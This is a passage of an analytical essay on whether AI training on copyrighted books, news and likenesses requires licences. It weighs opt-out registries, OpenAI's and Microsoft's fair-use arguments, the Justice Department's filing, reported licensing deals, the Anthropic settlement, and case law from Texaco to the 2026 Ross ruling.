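A registry entry also can't undo training that has already happened. Deleting a book from a company's files doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on it. RSL Media's *Protect your rights*, another page from the apparent pre-launch site, acknowledges that AI "has already learned from hundreds of millions" of creative works without permission. The Foundation replies in the FAQ that registration is "insurance for the future".

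That description is fair, though it may be understated for faces and voices. A company can stop an existing model from producing the actor's voice by blocking requests for it, whatever the model learned in training. A novelist who objects to the training itself has no comparable remedy and can only keep her book out of the next model.

Another difficulty is that copies of a photograph or song soon lose the owner's label. At a meeting of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the presenters of a rival system called TDM·AI explained that social media platforms often strip out the information stored inside a file, including any instruction about AI. Their system computes a fingerprint from the file's content and links the instruction to that fingerprint. A developer who finds a copy elsewhere can compute its fingerprint and look for a match.

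The Foundation answers that its declarations apply to a person or work wherever that person or work appears. This defines what the actor's prohibition is meant to cover, but it doesn't help a developer recognise her in an unlabelled clip. A file's fingerprint wouldn't help much either if a fan filmed the clip in the street yesterday, because there would be no earlier file to match. The developer would have to run face or voice recognition on its training data, which means identifying everybody else in it too, and many of those people would reasonably object.

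There are also several competing ways to state a preference. Venable lists five, including one from the internet company Cloudflare and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A conscientious developer might have to check them all. RSL has made some effort to address this by incorporating Cloudflare's terms and leaving room for the Task Force's.

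Disputed ownership is harder to fix with software. The registry can verify a woman's identity, but that doesn't establish that she owns a song. Two people may have written it together and disagree about licensing it, and Venable notes that the Foundation hasn't specified how it will handle joint works, works made for an employer or characters that belong to a studio. If the Foundation adopted RSL's rule that prohibitions override permissions, either songwriter could block a licence the other wanted, but without that rule, either could license the song over the other's objection.

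The actor could have this problem too. The characters area is due to include a character's voice, so a studio could mark a cartoon fox "allowed" while the woman who voices the fox has marked that same voice, her own, "prohibited". The Foundation's general reply to such problems is to work with agents, guilds and licensing organisations, which often know who owns what. That should settle many ordinary cases, but someone still has to decide when two of those organisations disagree, and the Foundation has said that it doesn't administer rights.

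Most people will never register, and it isn't clear what a developer should conclude from a missing entry. The Foundation's stated principle, in RSL Media's May release, is that "consent must come first", which suggests that a missing entry means no consent. But the pre-launch FAQ told creators that AI can copy their work "unless you tell it not to". That may have been only a description of how companies behave, though it reads like a reason to opt out. RSL tells developers not to assume more permission than an entry gives, but that doesn't help when there is no entry.

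The Foundation could remove much of the doubt by stating in the standard itself that a missing entry is not consent. It has good reason to do so, because OpenAI already treats some news publishers' silence towards its browsing software as permission, and a widely used registry of refusals would let a company make the same argument about anyone not listed.

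## The case for training without permission

OpenAI and Microsoft say they needed no licence to train on these works, whether or not they could have got one. Their main argument is about the purpose of training. Their fallback argument is that licensing is difficult, and this is the part the coalition disputes.

### Learning from books without republishing them

Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the book cases contains the plainest version of the argument. People buy John Grisham's *The Street Lawyer* for entertainment "on the beach or the bus". OpenAI used the text to build software that answers questions, not to read it for pleasure or help anyone else read it.

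The best evidence for this account is how OpenAI's engineers grade a model, which the company's lawyers describe in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Software scores the model's guesses during training, but the engineers care most about its score on other texts, which they never use to adjust the model. The lawyers compare the first score to a practice exam with an answer key and the second to the real exam. A model that had only memorised Grisham would do well on the practice exam but fail the real one. So the engineers seem to want general ability rather than a stored copy, although a model with general ability can still memorise some passages.

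Against the newspapers, OpenAI's lawyers rely more on the argument that "[n]obody owns facts" (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). They argue that the publishers can't stop ChatGPT from telling people that Gustavo Dudamel is the new music director of the New York Philharmonic. They also call the articles "literally, old news", since over 95% of the Times articles at issue predate OpenAI's founding in November 2015 and two-thirds predate 1981. The argument about facts works better for newspapers than for novels, because few people read novelists like George R.R. Martin to learn facts.

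The defendants also have good precedents. In the Google Books case of 2015, the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan 20 million books, keep an image of every page and show users short snippets. Microsoft's lawyers argue that if copying books to build a search tool is fair, copying them to build something with many more uses must be fair too. OpenAI's lawyers add that the experts in that case pieced together 16% of a book from snippets. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent the models more than 250 million prompts and extracted text from less than 2.6% of their clients' works. When they did extract text, it made up less than 4.4% of the work on average.

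The other precedent is *Sony v. Connectix*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2000 that doesn't bind Stein. Connectix copied the PlayStation's operating system to find out how it worked, then sold software that ran PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. The court ruled that the copying was fair use. Microsoft's lawyers say OpenAI similarly used books to "reverse engineer the functional components that enable the act of expression itself".

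*Connectix* may be the more useful of the two. Google Books helps people find books, so it was never much of a threat to authors, whereas Connectix competed directly with Sony and still won its case. But Connectix had to copy Sony's code to learn how that particular machine worked, while OpenAI could have learned English grammar without any particular novel.

The press reports of the coalition's brief mention no reply to any of these arguments. Showing that licences are workable doesn't answer them, since the Supreme Court wrote in 1994 that if a use is otherwise fair, "no permission need be sought or granted". The Foundation's moral case for consent doesn't answer them either, unless the coalition can connect it to a right that copyright gives.

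### Three meanings of "impossible"

OpenAI told a House of Lords committee on large language models that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. The claim became famous in January 2024, when newspapers reported on the company's written evidence.

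OpenAI's statement is about needing copyrighted works, not about licensing them. A developer could agree that it needs the works and then pay for them. OpenAI made the statement almost three years ago to British legislators, not to Judge Stein.

Neither company uses the word "impossible" in its opening brief's discussion of the licensing market. They may have used it later, since ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026) shows both sides planning to file briefs until November. Their September arguments amount to three separate claims.

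| Claim | Who makes it in the opening briefs | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Good models need copyrighted works | Both companies, mostly by implication | An equally good model trained only on text that is free of copyright |
| Nobody could get permission for so many works | Microsoft, in softer words | A practical way to find the owners and get their answers |
| Permission would cost too much | Both, with OpenAI the more direct | Licences that cost less than the works add to the model |

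For the first claim, OpenAI's lawyers say the company trained its earliest models on self-published books and other web text, then found that it needed more text and more variety. Microsoft's lawyers say only the internet has enough of both. They say the published size of leading models' training sets grew from 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2023 to about 18 trillion by late 2024. Since copyright attaches to new writing automatically, a collection that large will include a lot of protected work. The coalition doesn't need to dispute this, because its members want AI companies to use copyrighted work with permission, and greater demand for that work helps anyone selling it.

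Microsoft comes closest to the second claim. Its lawyers say a developer needs works by millions of authors, who are "dispersed, difficult to identify, and costly to negotiate or contract with". Someone who posted a long film review under a made-up name in 2009 probably owns the copyright, may not know it, and would be very hard to find. The claim that getting permission is "impossible" is close to true for people like her.

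It is much less true of the plaintiffs, since anyone can find the New York Times or John Grisham's publisher. The Foundation's registry could help with people in between, such as a working illustrator with no agent, once they register, but it does not help with the film reviewer. A developer could license what it can and leave her out, but it would then need to know whether the remaining text was enough to train a good model, which brings back the first claim.

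OpenAI's lawyers base their cost argument on the size of the collection, in which any one work is "an infinitesimally small part of the whole". A licence could cost more to arrange than the work is worth, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer set aside $1 billion for licences and divided it by length across 18 trillion tokens. A 100,000-word novel, at around 130,000 tokens, would earn about $7, which is less than a lawyer's fee for handling the request.

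But the developer wouldn't have to negotiate separately for every novel. A publisher controlling the rights to 50,000 similar books could sign one contract, worth about $360,000 by the same arithmetic. OpenAI's lawyers claim only in a parenthesis that their point also holds for "groups of works", though this is the claim they most need to argue for.

Dividing the money by length is also crude. The plaintiffs say their writing is worth more to a model than ordinary web text. Microsoft's lawyers doubt it and say any extra value would come from good English, useful facts and insightful ideas, which no author owns. They compare the training to a professor teaching a stanza of "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird", which is still fair even if the poem suits the lesson well.

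CAA's experience with film stars is poor evidence about whether anyone can arrange millions of licences worth a few dollars each.

Both companies offer these arguments only as a fallback, so their main argument would stand even if the coalition proved that licensing works. OpenAI's lawyers introduce the cost argument with "Even if the Court were to consider" this kind of harm. Microsoft's lawyers add that a company may pay for a licence just to avoid a lawsuit.

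### The Justice Department's filing

The Justice Department took OpenAI's side three days before the companies filed their own motions. The court's stamp and the signature on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) are both dated 1 September, and Sag (2026) gives the same date in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. Katz (2026), in *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Fight*, says the government filed on a Wednesday, which would be 2 September, but may have used the day the news broke.

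A federal statute lets the Department tell a court about the government's interests without asking the judge's permission. Its lawyers called training on written works "exceedingly transformative" and said it would be legally incorrect to generally require developers to get licences for it. They gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. They argued that if competition from a writer's later work counted against the copying she had learned from, Didion would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

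The example is better than the usual comparison with reading, because Didion did make copies. But it doesn't fully address the worry behind market dilution, because the authors fear a machine that can write any number of books, and Didion could write only so many.

The Department left fairly few questions about outputs open. It accepted that a model that reconstructs and distributes someone's article may not be making a transformative use of it, and said courts could assess particular outputs case by case. But it argued that text that doesn't substantially resemble the original can't cause the kind of harm that counts, and that a "tiny sliver" of near-copies wouldn't justify a remedy that threatened training.

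The Department treated acquisition, training and output as separate stages and addressed only training, so it gave OpenAI no direct help with its downloads of books from LibGen, the pirate library. Its reasoning could even hurt OpenAI, which wants Stein to treat downloading and training as a single use, while the Department insists on judging each use separately. The authors could ask why downloading from a pirate site isn't also a separate use. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it downloaded the books in order to train, whereas outputs serve whatever purpose the user has in mind.

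The government gave two main reasons for getting involved, national security and competition. The armed forces and intelligence agencies want advanced AI, and the Department fears that licensing would hold American developers back against rivals in countries that don't consistently respect American copyrights. On competition, the Department said that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, and that much of the money would go to established publishers, as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". Its dislike of those companies shows in one of its examples of AI helping independent publishing, a writer who used a language model in criticising the Times's coverage of data centres and water.

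The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* that Stein doesn't have to follow any of this. The Department also doesn't speak for the whole government. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office treated lost licensing markets and competing outputs as relevant to fair use. The Department's lawyers called that reasoning "threadbare". According to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*, the filing surprised key agencies.

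The Department's argument is awkward for the coalition because it doesn't depend on licensing being impossible. In a footnote, the Department took no position on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible. It said licensing would slow American companies down even if they could manage it. The coalition can't rebut this argument by showing that licences are workable, and no report of the coalition's brief mentions a reply about foreign competition.

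The coalition and the administration are much closer on faces and voices. The Department noted that the President's policy framework of March 2026 encourages Congress to consider protecting people from unauthorised digital replicas. Blanchett could therefore get much of what she wants for her face from the administration, even though it opposes her on books. The framework also invites Congress to consider collective licensing systems, but leaves open when a licence is required.

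### Whether owners should have a veto

Some groups supporting the defendants care more about fair use than about OpenAI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, and Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors, worry about how a win for the plaintiffs would affect everybody else. Kang, writing for Authors Alliance, says authors build on existing works and need fair use to protect learning, research and creative reuse.

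Copyright was never meant to give owners control over every use. A novelist who would happily license a film might never let a hostile critic quote the worst paragraph in the book. A better licensing system wouldn't help the critic, because the novelist isn't holding out for more money. Fair use lets the critic quote it anyway.

Authors Alliance fears that a market dilution rule made for AI will spread beyond it. Its brief calls such dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". EFF gives the example of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels. If readers buy AI-assisted romances that copy nothing from the novels, copyright gives Quinn no right to keep those books off the market. EFF had already opposed the dilution theory in April, in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in a music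 copyright case against Anthropic.

These concerns are serious, but the case for overriding an owner's veto is stronger for criticism than for training. A critic needs the particular novel they are writing about, while a developer, by OpenAI's account, loses almost nothing by leaving out any one novel. The veto becomes a problem for developers only when a great many owners use it.

The Foundation offers a veto to anyone who chooses "prohibited". Showing that licences are workable doesn't establish that owners should be able to refuse them. It also doesn't settle whether a scholar could run software over ten thousand novels to study how dialogue has changed. Under RSL, the owner decides whether to make an exception for schools, and Authors Alliance doesn't want research to depend on the owner's decision.

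### Who could afford the licences

The Department's argument about competition is a little strange in a case where the defendants are OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's lawyers say that OpenAI had the engineers and could collect the data but lacked the supercomputers, so Microsoft supplied the machines and a lot of money. A small company already can't train a leading model from scratch, and although licence fees would make this worse, they aren't what keeps most companies out.

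The argument is stronger for a university lab or a startup building a smaller model, which might not be able to afford even modest fees. Yet PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) lists a group of AI startups among those supporting the plaintiffs. One possible reason is that companies that pay for their data don't want to compete with one that took it. Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes concentrated corporate power, also supports the news publishers. Kang reports that it sees OpenAI's unlicensed copying as itself a competition problem.

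The coalition can help smaller developers with a free public registry, which would spare each company the expense of finding out alone who owns what. But developers would still have to pay the fee, and part of CAA's job is to get its clients high fees. None of the Foundation's three choices requires a lower price for small companies, though someone who chose "allowed with terms" could offer one.

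### AI tools for creators

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and Runway, which makes AI video models, filed a 35-page brief supporting the defendants. According to PayAuthors, they argue that generative AI drives human creativity rather than diminishing it, and that these public benefits weigh strongly in favour of fair use. Midjourney has an interest in the outcome because film studios and artists are suing it too.

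The plaintiffs' own use of AI is more persuasive evidence for OpenAI. The Times uses OpenAI's models through an internal tool called ChatExplorer, and for advertising and branding campaigns. Microsoft's lawyers say most people involved in the case, including the plaintiffs, already use such tools regularly. It is hard for a publisher to argue that the technology has nothing to offer writers while its own newsroom uses it, though redactions hide much of what the plaintiffs do with these tools.

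The disagreement is about whether the benefits of AI models justify copying training data without permission. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle* allows a judge to consider the public benefits of the copying. But a screenwriter gets the same help from a model whether or not its developer paid for the training data. The benefits favour unlicensed copying only if licensing would have stopped companies from building these models or made the models much worse.

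The coalition's claim that licensing works matters most here, because the defendants can't take full credit for ChatGPT's benefits if they could have produced them with permission. To support this argument, the coalition would need evidence that a fully licensed model could be nearly as good. A registry can show who is willing to license their work, but not how well a model trained on that work would perform.

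## Whether AI training can be licensed at scale and whether that counts in law

AI companies, including OpenAI, already pay for training data. In its brief for the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance cites nine deals between rightsholders and AI companies, dating from July 2023 to August 2026. In nearly all of them, the seller is a single large rightsholder.

### What AI companies have bought so far

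The parties usually keep the price secret, so the sums below come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported the News Corp and New York Times figures. Reuters reported the Reddit figure, and Bloomberg identified Microsoft as HarperCollins's customer.

| Seller and buyer | Date | What the deal covers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, OpenAI | July 2023 | Part of the agency's text archive | Undisclosed |
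| Axel Springer, OpenAI | December 2023 | Articles for training, and summaries in ChatGPT | Undisclosed |
| Reddit, Google | February 2024 | Posts by Reddit's users | $60 million a year |
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Current and archived articles | Over $250 million across five years, partly in credits |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | November 2024 | Selected nonfiction books, if the author agrees | $5,000 a book for three years |
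| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | Articles, recipes and sports coverage, for training and display | $20–25 million a year |
| Major record labels, Klay | November 2025 | Recordings to train a music generator | Undisclosed |

The Amazon deal is the most useful one for the news publishers because the Times sold Amazon the kind of permission it says OpenAI should have bought. That makes it hard to argue that nobody will pay for a newspaper archive. In a footnote to their motion in the book cases, OpenAI's lawyers predict that the authors will make a similar argument by pointing to OpenAI's own partnerships. The lawyers say these partnerships don't change the analysis.

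Microsoft's lawyers argue that companies sometimes pay just to avoid a lawsuit, and some deals fit that description. Universal Music licensed its catalogue to the music generator Udio in October 2025 as part of a settlement. But OpenAI signed with the Associated Press before any news publisher had sued it, so fear of litigation probably doesn't fully explain why companies buy licenses.

Some of the Alliance's examples are not training licences. Getty Images' agreement with the search company Perplexity, for example, lets Perplexity display Getty's photographs. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), an online list last updated in October 2026, also includes partnerships and text-mining licences alongside AI licences. Anyone who counts the entries will therefore overestimate how many companies have paid to train AI.

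Another problem is that the earliest deal the Alliance cites came four months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For GPT-4 and earlier models, the deals are evidence of a market that was about to develop, and OpenAI can argue that little training data was available to license when it collected the data.

Music offers the strongest case that licensing at scale is possible. Pryor Cashman, a law firm that wrote a brief in music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic, says the industry already licenses works on a large scale to big technology companies, including ones that invest in generative AI. The RIAA, the record labels' trade association, makes a similar claim in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). But three companies own most commercially successful recordings, so a developer can license much of popular music by negotiating with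 only those three, while no similarly small group of sellers could license much of the web.

### Permission from individuals

Book publishers often can't sell training rights on their own. According to Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey*, Meta looked into licensing books and found that individual authors had generally kept the right to license their work for AI training. HarperCollins therefore had to ask its authors one at a time, offering each of them half of the $5,000. A developer that wanted to license 50,000 novels in one contract might also need thousands of authors to agree.

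In 2001, the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Tasini* that the Times and other publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting their articles into databases such as LexisNexis without permission. A company that licenses a newspaper's archive gets only the rights the newspaper owns.

The HarperCollins deal shows that a developer can ask individual authors for permission and pay them a meaningful amount, but also that the process is slow and selective. The buyer wanted particular nonfiction books, so the $5,000 it was willing to pay for each is weak evidence of what it would pay for an average book.

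Reddit comes much closer to licensing at scale. Its users keep the copyright in their posts, but the terms of service allow Reddit to license them, so Google could get the writing of millions of people through one contract. Although no developer could find the amateur film reviewer, her review may be easy to license if she posted it on a platform that still exists.

OpenAI's agreement with Reddit is awkward for both sides. OpenAI can't easily argue that writing by millions of strangers is impossible to license. But the Foundation wants people to decide for themselves how AI companies may use their work, and a clause in terms of service that almost nobody reads is a poor substitute for asking them. Reddit's users also don't get a share of the fee.

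The evidence that AI training can be licensed is strong for large archives and for platforms that already hold their users' permission, and fairly good for authors with publishers, at least in small numbers. No deal in the table shows that a developer can find the owners of everything else on the open web and get their answers.

### The Anthropic settlement as a price

The best-known price for a book comes from the Anthropic settlement, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,109 each before legal fees. *What does the biggest AI copyright payout in history actually change* (May, 2026) examines the settlement from the point of view of creative workers. The settlement received final court approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files.

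The table below uses that figure as a hypothetical price for other collections, in two ways. The first applies $3,109 to every work, however short. The second treats $3,109 as the price of a 100,000-word book, or 3.1 cents a word, and assumes that a news article is 800 words long.

| Collection | At $3,109 a work | At 3.1 cents a word |
|---|---|---|
| 194 books in the present motions | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
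| 6.3 million news articles that OpenAI says the publishers traced to training | $19.6 billion | $157 million |
| All 10.8 million works the news publishers assert | $33.6 billion | $269 million |
| 20 million books, as many as Google scanned | $62 billion | $62 billion |
| A training set of 18 trillion tokens | Depends on the number of works | $430 billion |

The choice of method changes the news publishers' total by a factor of 125. The settlement covered only books, so it doesn't settle which method is right. A price of $3,109 is also far above the $7 or so that a novel would earn from a $1 billion budget. Neither is a market price, since the first is derived from a lawsuit and the second from an arbitrary budget.

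Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* explains that Anthropic was paying to end a lawsuit over piracy, the part of the case on which Alsup had refused it summary judgment. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,460 books, the total could have been from $362 million to $72 billion. The $1.5 billion settlement mostly reflects how the two sides judged that risk.

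Most writing on the web could never earn such a rate, because an owner generally qualifies for those fixed awards only by registering the copyright in time, and few people register blog posts. The settlement also left out books that didn't meet its registration rules. But $3,109 isn't an upper limit, since HarperCollins's customer reportedly paid $5,000 a book for only three years. The settlement gave Anthropic no permission to train on the books in future.

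The figure is a better guide to what OpenAI might owe for downloading books from LibGen, because that is much closer to what Anthropic paid for.

### When a lost fee counts as harm

Suppose a critic quotes a paragraph of a novel without paying, and the publisher says it would have charged $50. If the missing $50 counts as market harm, every unpaid use is harmful, because the owner could always have charged something. The circularity objection is that the publisher was entitled to the $50 only if the critic needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. OpenAI's lawyers quote the Second Circuit's observation that "by definition every fair use involves some loss of royalty revenue".

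A court can't solve the problem by ignoring all lost fees. A novelist whose book is made into a film without her permission has clearly lost a licence fee, so courts need a way to distinguish her fee from the critic's $50.

The Second Circuit's main ruling on whether lost licensing fees count against fair use is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Texaco's scientists photocopied journal articles and kept the copies in their files. Publishers couldn't easily sell single articles, but they had set up the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold companies permission to photocopy. The court counted the lost fees against Texaco because this was a workable market. It reasoned that an unauthorised use is less fair "when there is a ready market or means to pay for the use".

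That ruling is the best precedent for the coalition. If easier payment makes unpaid copying less fair, evidence that training licences are workable is relevant to the case. The majority answered the circularity objection by saying that the reasoning is circular only if the availability of a licence settles the whole question. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the photocopying market would never fully develop unless courts first rejected fair use, and that the majority was therefore relying on a market that its own ruling would help create.

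But Texaco's scientists used the articles for much the same purpose as any other subscriber. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the Second Circuit considered a different kind of use. A publisher wanted to include seven Grateful Dead concert images in an illustrated history of the band. It asked the owner for a licence, couldn't agree on a price, and printed small versions anyway.

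The court held that the book's use of the images as historical evidence was transformative, and that the owner couldn't claim the lost licence fee as harm. It didn't matter that the publisher had tried to license the images or had paid other owners to use theirs. The court also said an owner can't keep others out of a fair use market by starting to sell licences in it. OpenAI's lawyers rely heavily on this case because, if training is transformative enough, OpenAI's deals with newspapers don't prove that it needed permission, just as the publisher's offer didn't.

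*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) further weakens the coalition's argument. University libraries had scanned books so that people could search them, and the authors said a market for search licences might develop. The Second Circuit replied that lost licence fees count only when the use substitutes for the original, and that searching a book doesn't substitute for reading it.

But in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit counted Fox's lost licensing revenue even though it thought the use was somewhat transformative. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and sold clients a service for finding and watching clips. The comparison with ChatGPT is limited because TVEyes gave clients Fox's actual footage, whereas ChatGPT rarely gives users the authors' actual text.

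Courts can also consider whether licensing is practical. OpenAI's lawyers cite *White v. West Publishing* (2014), in which a lawyer objected to legal databases copying his court filings. A judge in Stein's court found no potential licensing market, because the cost of making deals with so many lawyers would be "prohibitively high". The coalition's evidence could help Stein distinguish that case, especially for the news publishers, who are far fewer and already sell licences. It would help the authors less if they had never licensed their books for training. OpenAI's lawyers address the authors' licensing history in their motion, but the point is redacted in the public version.

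### The rulings on AI training

Alsup and Chhabria both applied the circularity objection to training licences in 2025. In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted that a market for such licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act didn't entitle authors to exploit it. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria wrote that "whether such a market exists or is likely to develop is irrelevant". The coalition's evidence about workable licences would not have changed either judge's conclusion on this point.

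Chhabria thought that if AI companies needed copyrighted works as badly as they claimed, they would find a way to compensate the owners. But he did not think their ability to pay gave the owners a right to the money.

In a pre-publication report released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office said lost licensing opportunities should weigh against fair use where training licences are available or likely to be feasible. It added that there may be no market to harm where the barriers to licensing can't be overcome. This approach would let a judge treat newspaper archives differently from abandoned blogs, and it is close to what the coalition needs. However, the report doesn't bind Judge Stein, and Lowenstein Sandler describes the Justice Department as treating licensing mainly as a matter for legislation or private deals.

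Plaintiffs can cite a more recent case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, many based on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors attach to court opinions. The system answered lawyers' questions with passages from the opinions and never displayed the headnotes.

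Judge Stephanos Bibas first left most of the dispute for a jury. *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (Levi, Feirman and colleagues, 2025) describes how he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The nature of the headnotes and the amount Ross showed to users favoured Ross, but according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Bibas found that Ross threatened both Westlaw's business and its opportunities to license data.

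On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' copyright win over Ross Intelligence in the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

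The court also counted the market for training data. Mills quotes its finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters hadn't sold such licences, but it was training its own AI products on the headnotes, and the court held that the lack of outside sales didn't disprove a market. That standard is generous to owners. The Times's deal with Amazon is much stronger evidence of a market than Thomson Reuters had.

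Mills's headline goes too far in suggesting that an existing licensing market is enough to defeat fair use. The Third Circuit case involved Ross, which competed directly with Westlaw and whose system couldn't generate new text. At oral argument, Ross conceded that to a user its product and Westlaw's were the same "at some level", according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

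Commentators disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, treats it as a warning to companies like OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. The court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

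| Decision or report | How transformative was the use? | Did lost licence fees count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Texaco* (1994) | Barely, if at all | Yes |
| *Bill Graham* (2006) | Transformative | No |
| *Bartz* (2025) | Highly | No |
| *Kadrey* (2025) | Highly | No |
| Copyright Office (2025) | Depends on the model and its use | Yes, where licensing is feasible |
| *Ross* (2026) | Minimally at best | Yes |

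Judges counted licensing fees when the copier's purpose was close to the owner's, and refused to count them when it was very different. *Ross* therefore doesn't contradict *Bill Graham*, and Stein could agree with both, though only *Bill Graham* binds him.

More rulings may come before the judge in the OpenAI case rules. The Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other groups opposed summary judgment in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, another AI training case. The hearing in San Francisco was set for 30 October, the day the coalition filed its brief in New York.

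### Market dilution

The authors could show harm without relying on licences by arguing market dilution, the theory that machine-written books will take sales from their own. According to Kang, at least 44 of the 56 amicus briefs discuss this theory.

Its legal basis is weak. Chhabria suggested it in a case that Meta won, so his discussion wasn't necessary to the result, and Sag notes the Justice Department's complaint that he wrote it "without the benefit of briefing". *HathiTrust* also weighs against it, because the Second Circuit said in that case that economic harm from a transformative use doesn't count. OpenAI's lawyers add that harm of a kind that doesn't count legally still doesn't count when there is more of it.

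The authors' best reply is that no earlier copier could produce so many competing books. A court thinking only of search engines and photocopiers may not have meant to settle the question. But the authors would still need evidence of lost sales, and so far they have very little.

Dilution also fits poorly with the coalition's argument, because a model trained on licensed novels could flood the market just as easily as one trained on pirated copies. Licensing would pay authors something for that risk or let them refuse to take part, but their books could still face the same competition if enough other authors agreed.

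### If Stein accepts that licensing works

Even if Stein accepts everything the coalition says about the practicality of licensing, its evidence will probably help the plaintiffs very little if he also finds that training is highly transformative. *Bill Graham* and *HathiTrust* would lead him to disregard the lost fees, as Alsup did after accepting that a licensing market could develop.

If the judge finds that OpenAI used the works for much the same purpose as their authors, *Texaco* makes the evidence relevant and *Ross* supports it. But OpenAI would then also be losing on the question of purpose, and perhaps on other kinds of market harm, so the coalition would mostly be strengthening a case that already favored the plaintiffs.

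The brief could matter most if Stein finds training only modestly transformative. The Copyright Alliance urges that finding, arguing that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* undermines many of the fair use cases OpenAI relies on, and that a transformative purpose doesn't control the outcome. A working market for licences might decide a close case. It would help the newspapers, which have sold training licences, more than novelists who never have.

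Workable licences would also matter if OpenAI lost. The Second Circuit allows an owner to recover a reasonable licence fee as damages. Relying on a licence fee is not circular at that stage, because the court has already decided that the copier needed permission. A judge deciding whether to order OpenAI to stop using the works would also have to weigh the hardship to the company, which would be less if it could buy licences. The present motions are about liability, though, so the coalition may have made its most useful argument too early.

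## Whether copyright gives actors control over their faces and voices

A victory for the Times wouldn't give Cate Blanchett any new control over her face or voice. The Foundation campaigns on people's "work and likenesses" together, as Ray puts it, but the law treats them separately. Copyright protects the work, and whoever owns the copyright can license it. Likenesses are covered by other laws, mostly at the state level, and the rights usually belong at first to the person.

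### Where copyright stops

Copyright covers an original work that its author has fixed in some lasting form, such as a book, a film or a sound recording. A photograph of Blanchett and a recording of her voice both qualify, although the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer. Copyright doesn't cover her face, which has no author, or her voice itself. The Second Circuit made this distinction in 2020 in *In re Jackson*, a case about the rapper 50 Cent.

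The owner of a sound recording can stop people from copying the sounds on it. But the Copyright Act expressly allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. Congress wrote that rule in the 1970s, when only another singer could imitate a singer, but it also covers imitations made by software.

The right of publicity fills part of the gap by letting people control commercial uses of their name, face or voice, but the extent of that control depends on the state. New York's courts never created such a right, so New Yorkers rely on a statute that forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. California has a statute and a broader right that judges developed. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 expressly covers simulated voices.

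Right of publicity laws generally make exceptions for news and commentary. A newspaper can print Blanchett's picture beside a bad review without asking her, so even a strong right of publicity does not require permission for every use.

### How Bette Midler won without copyright

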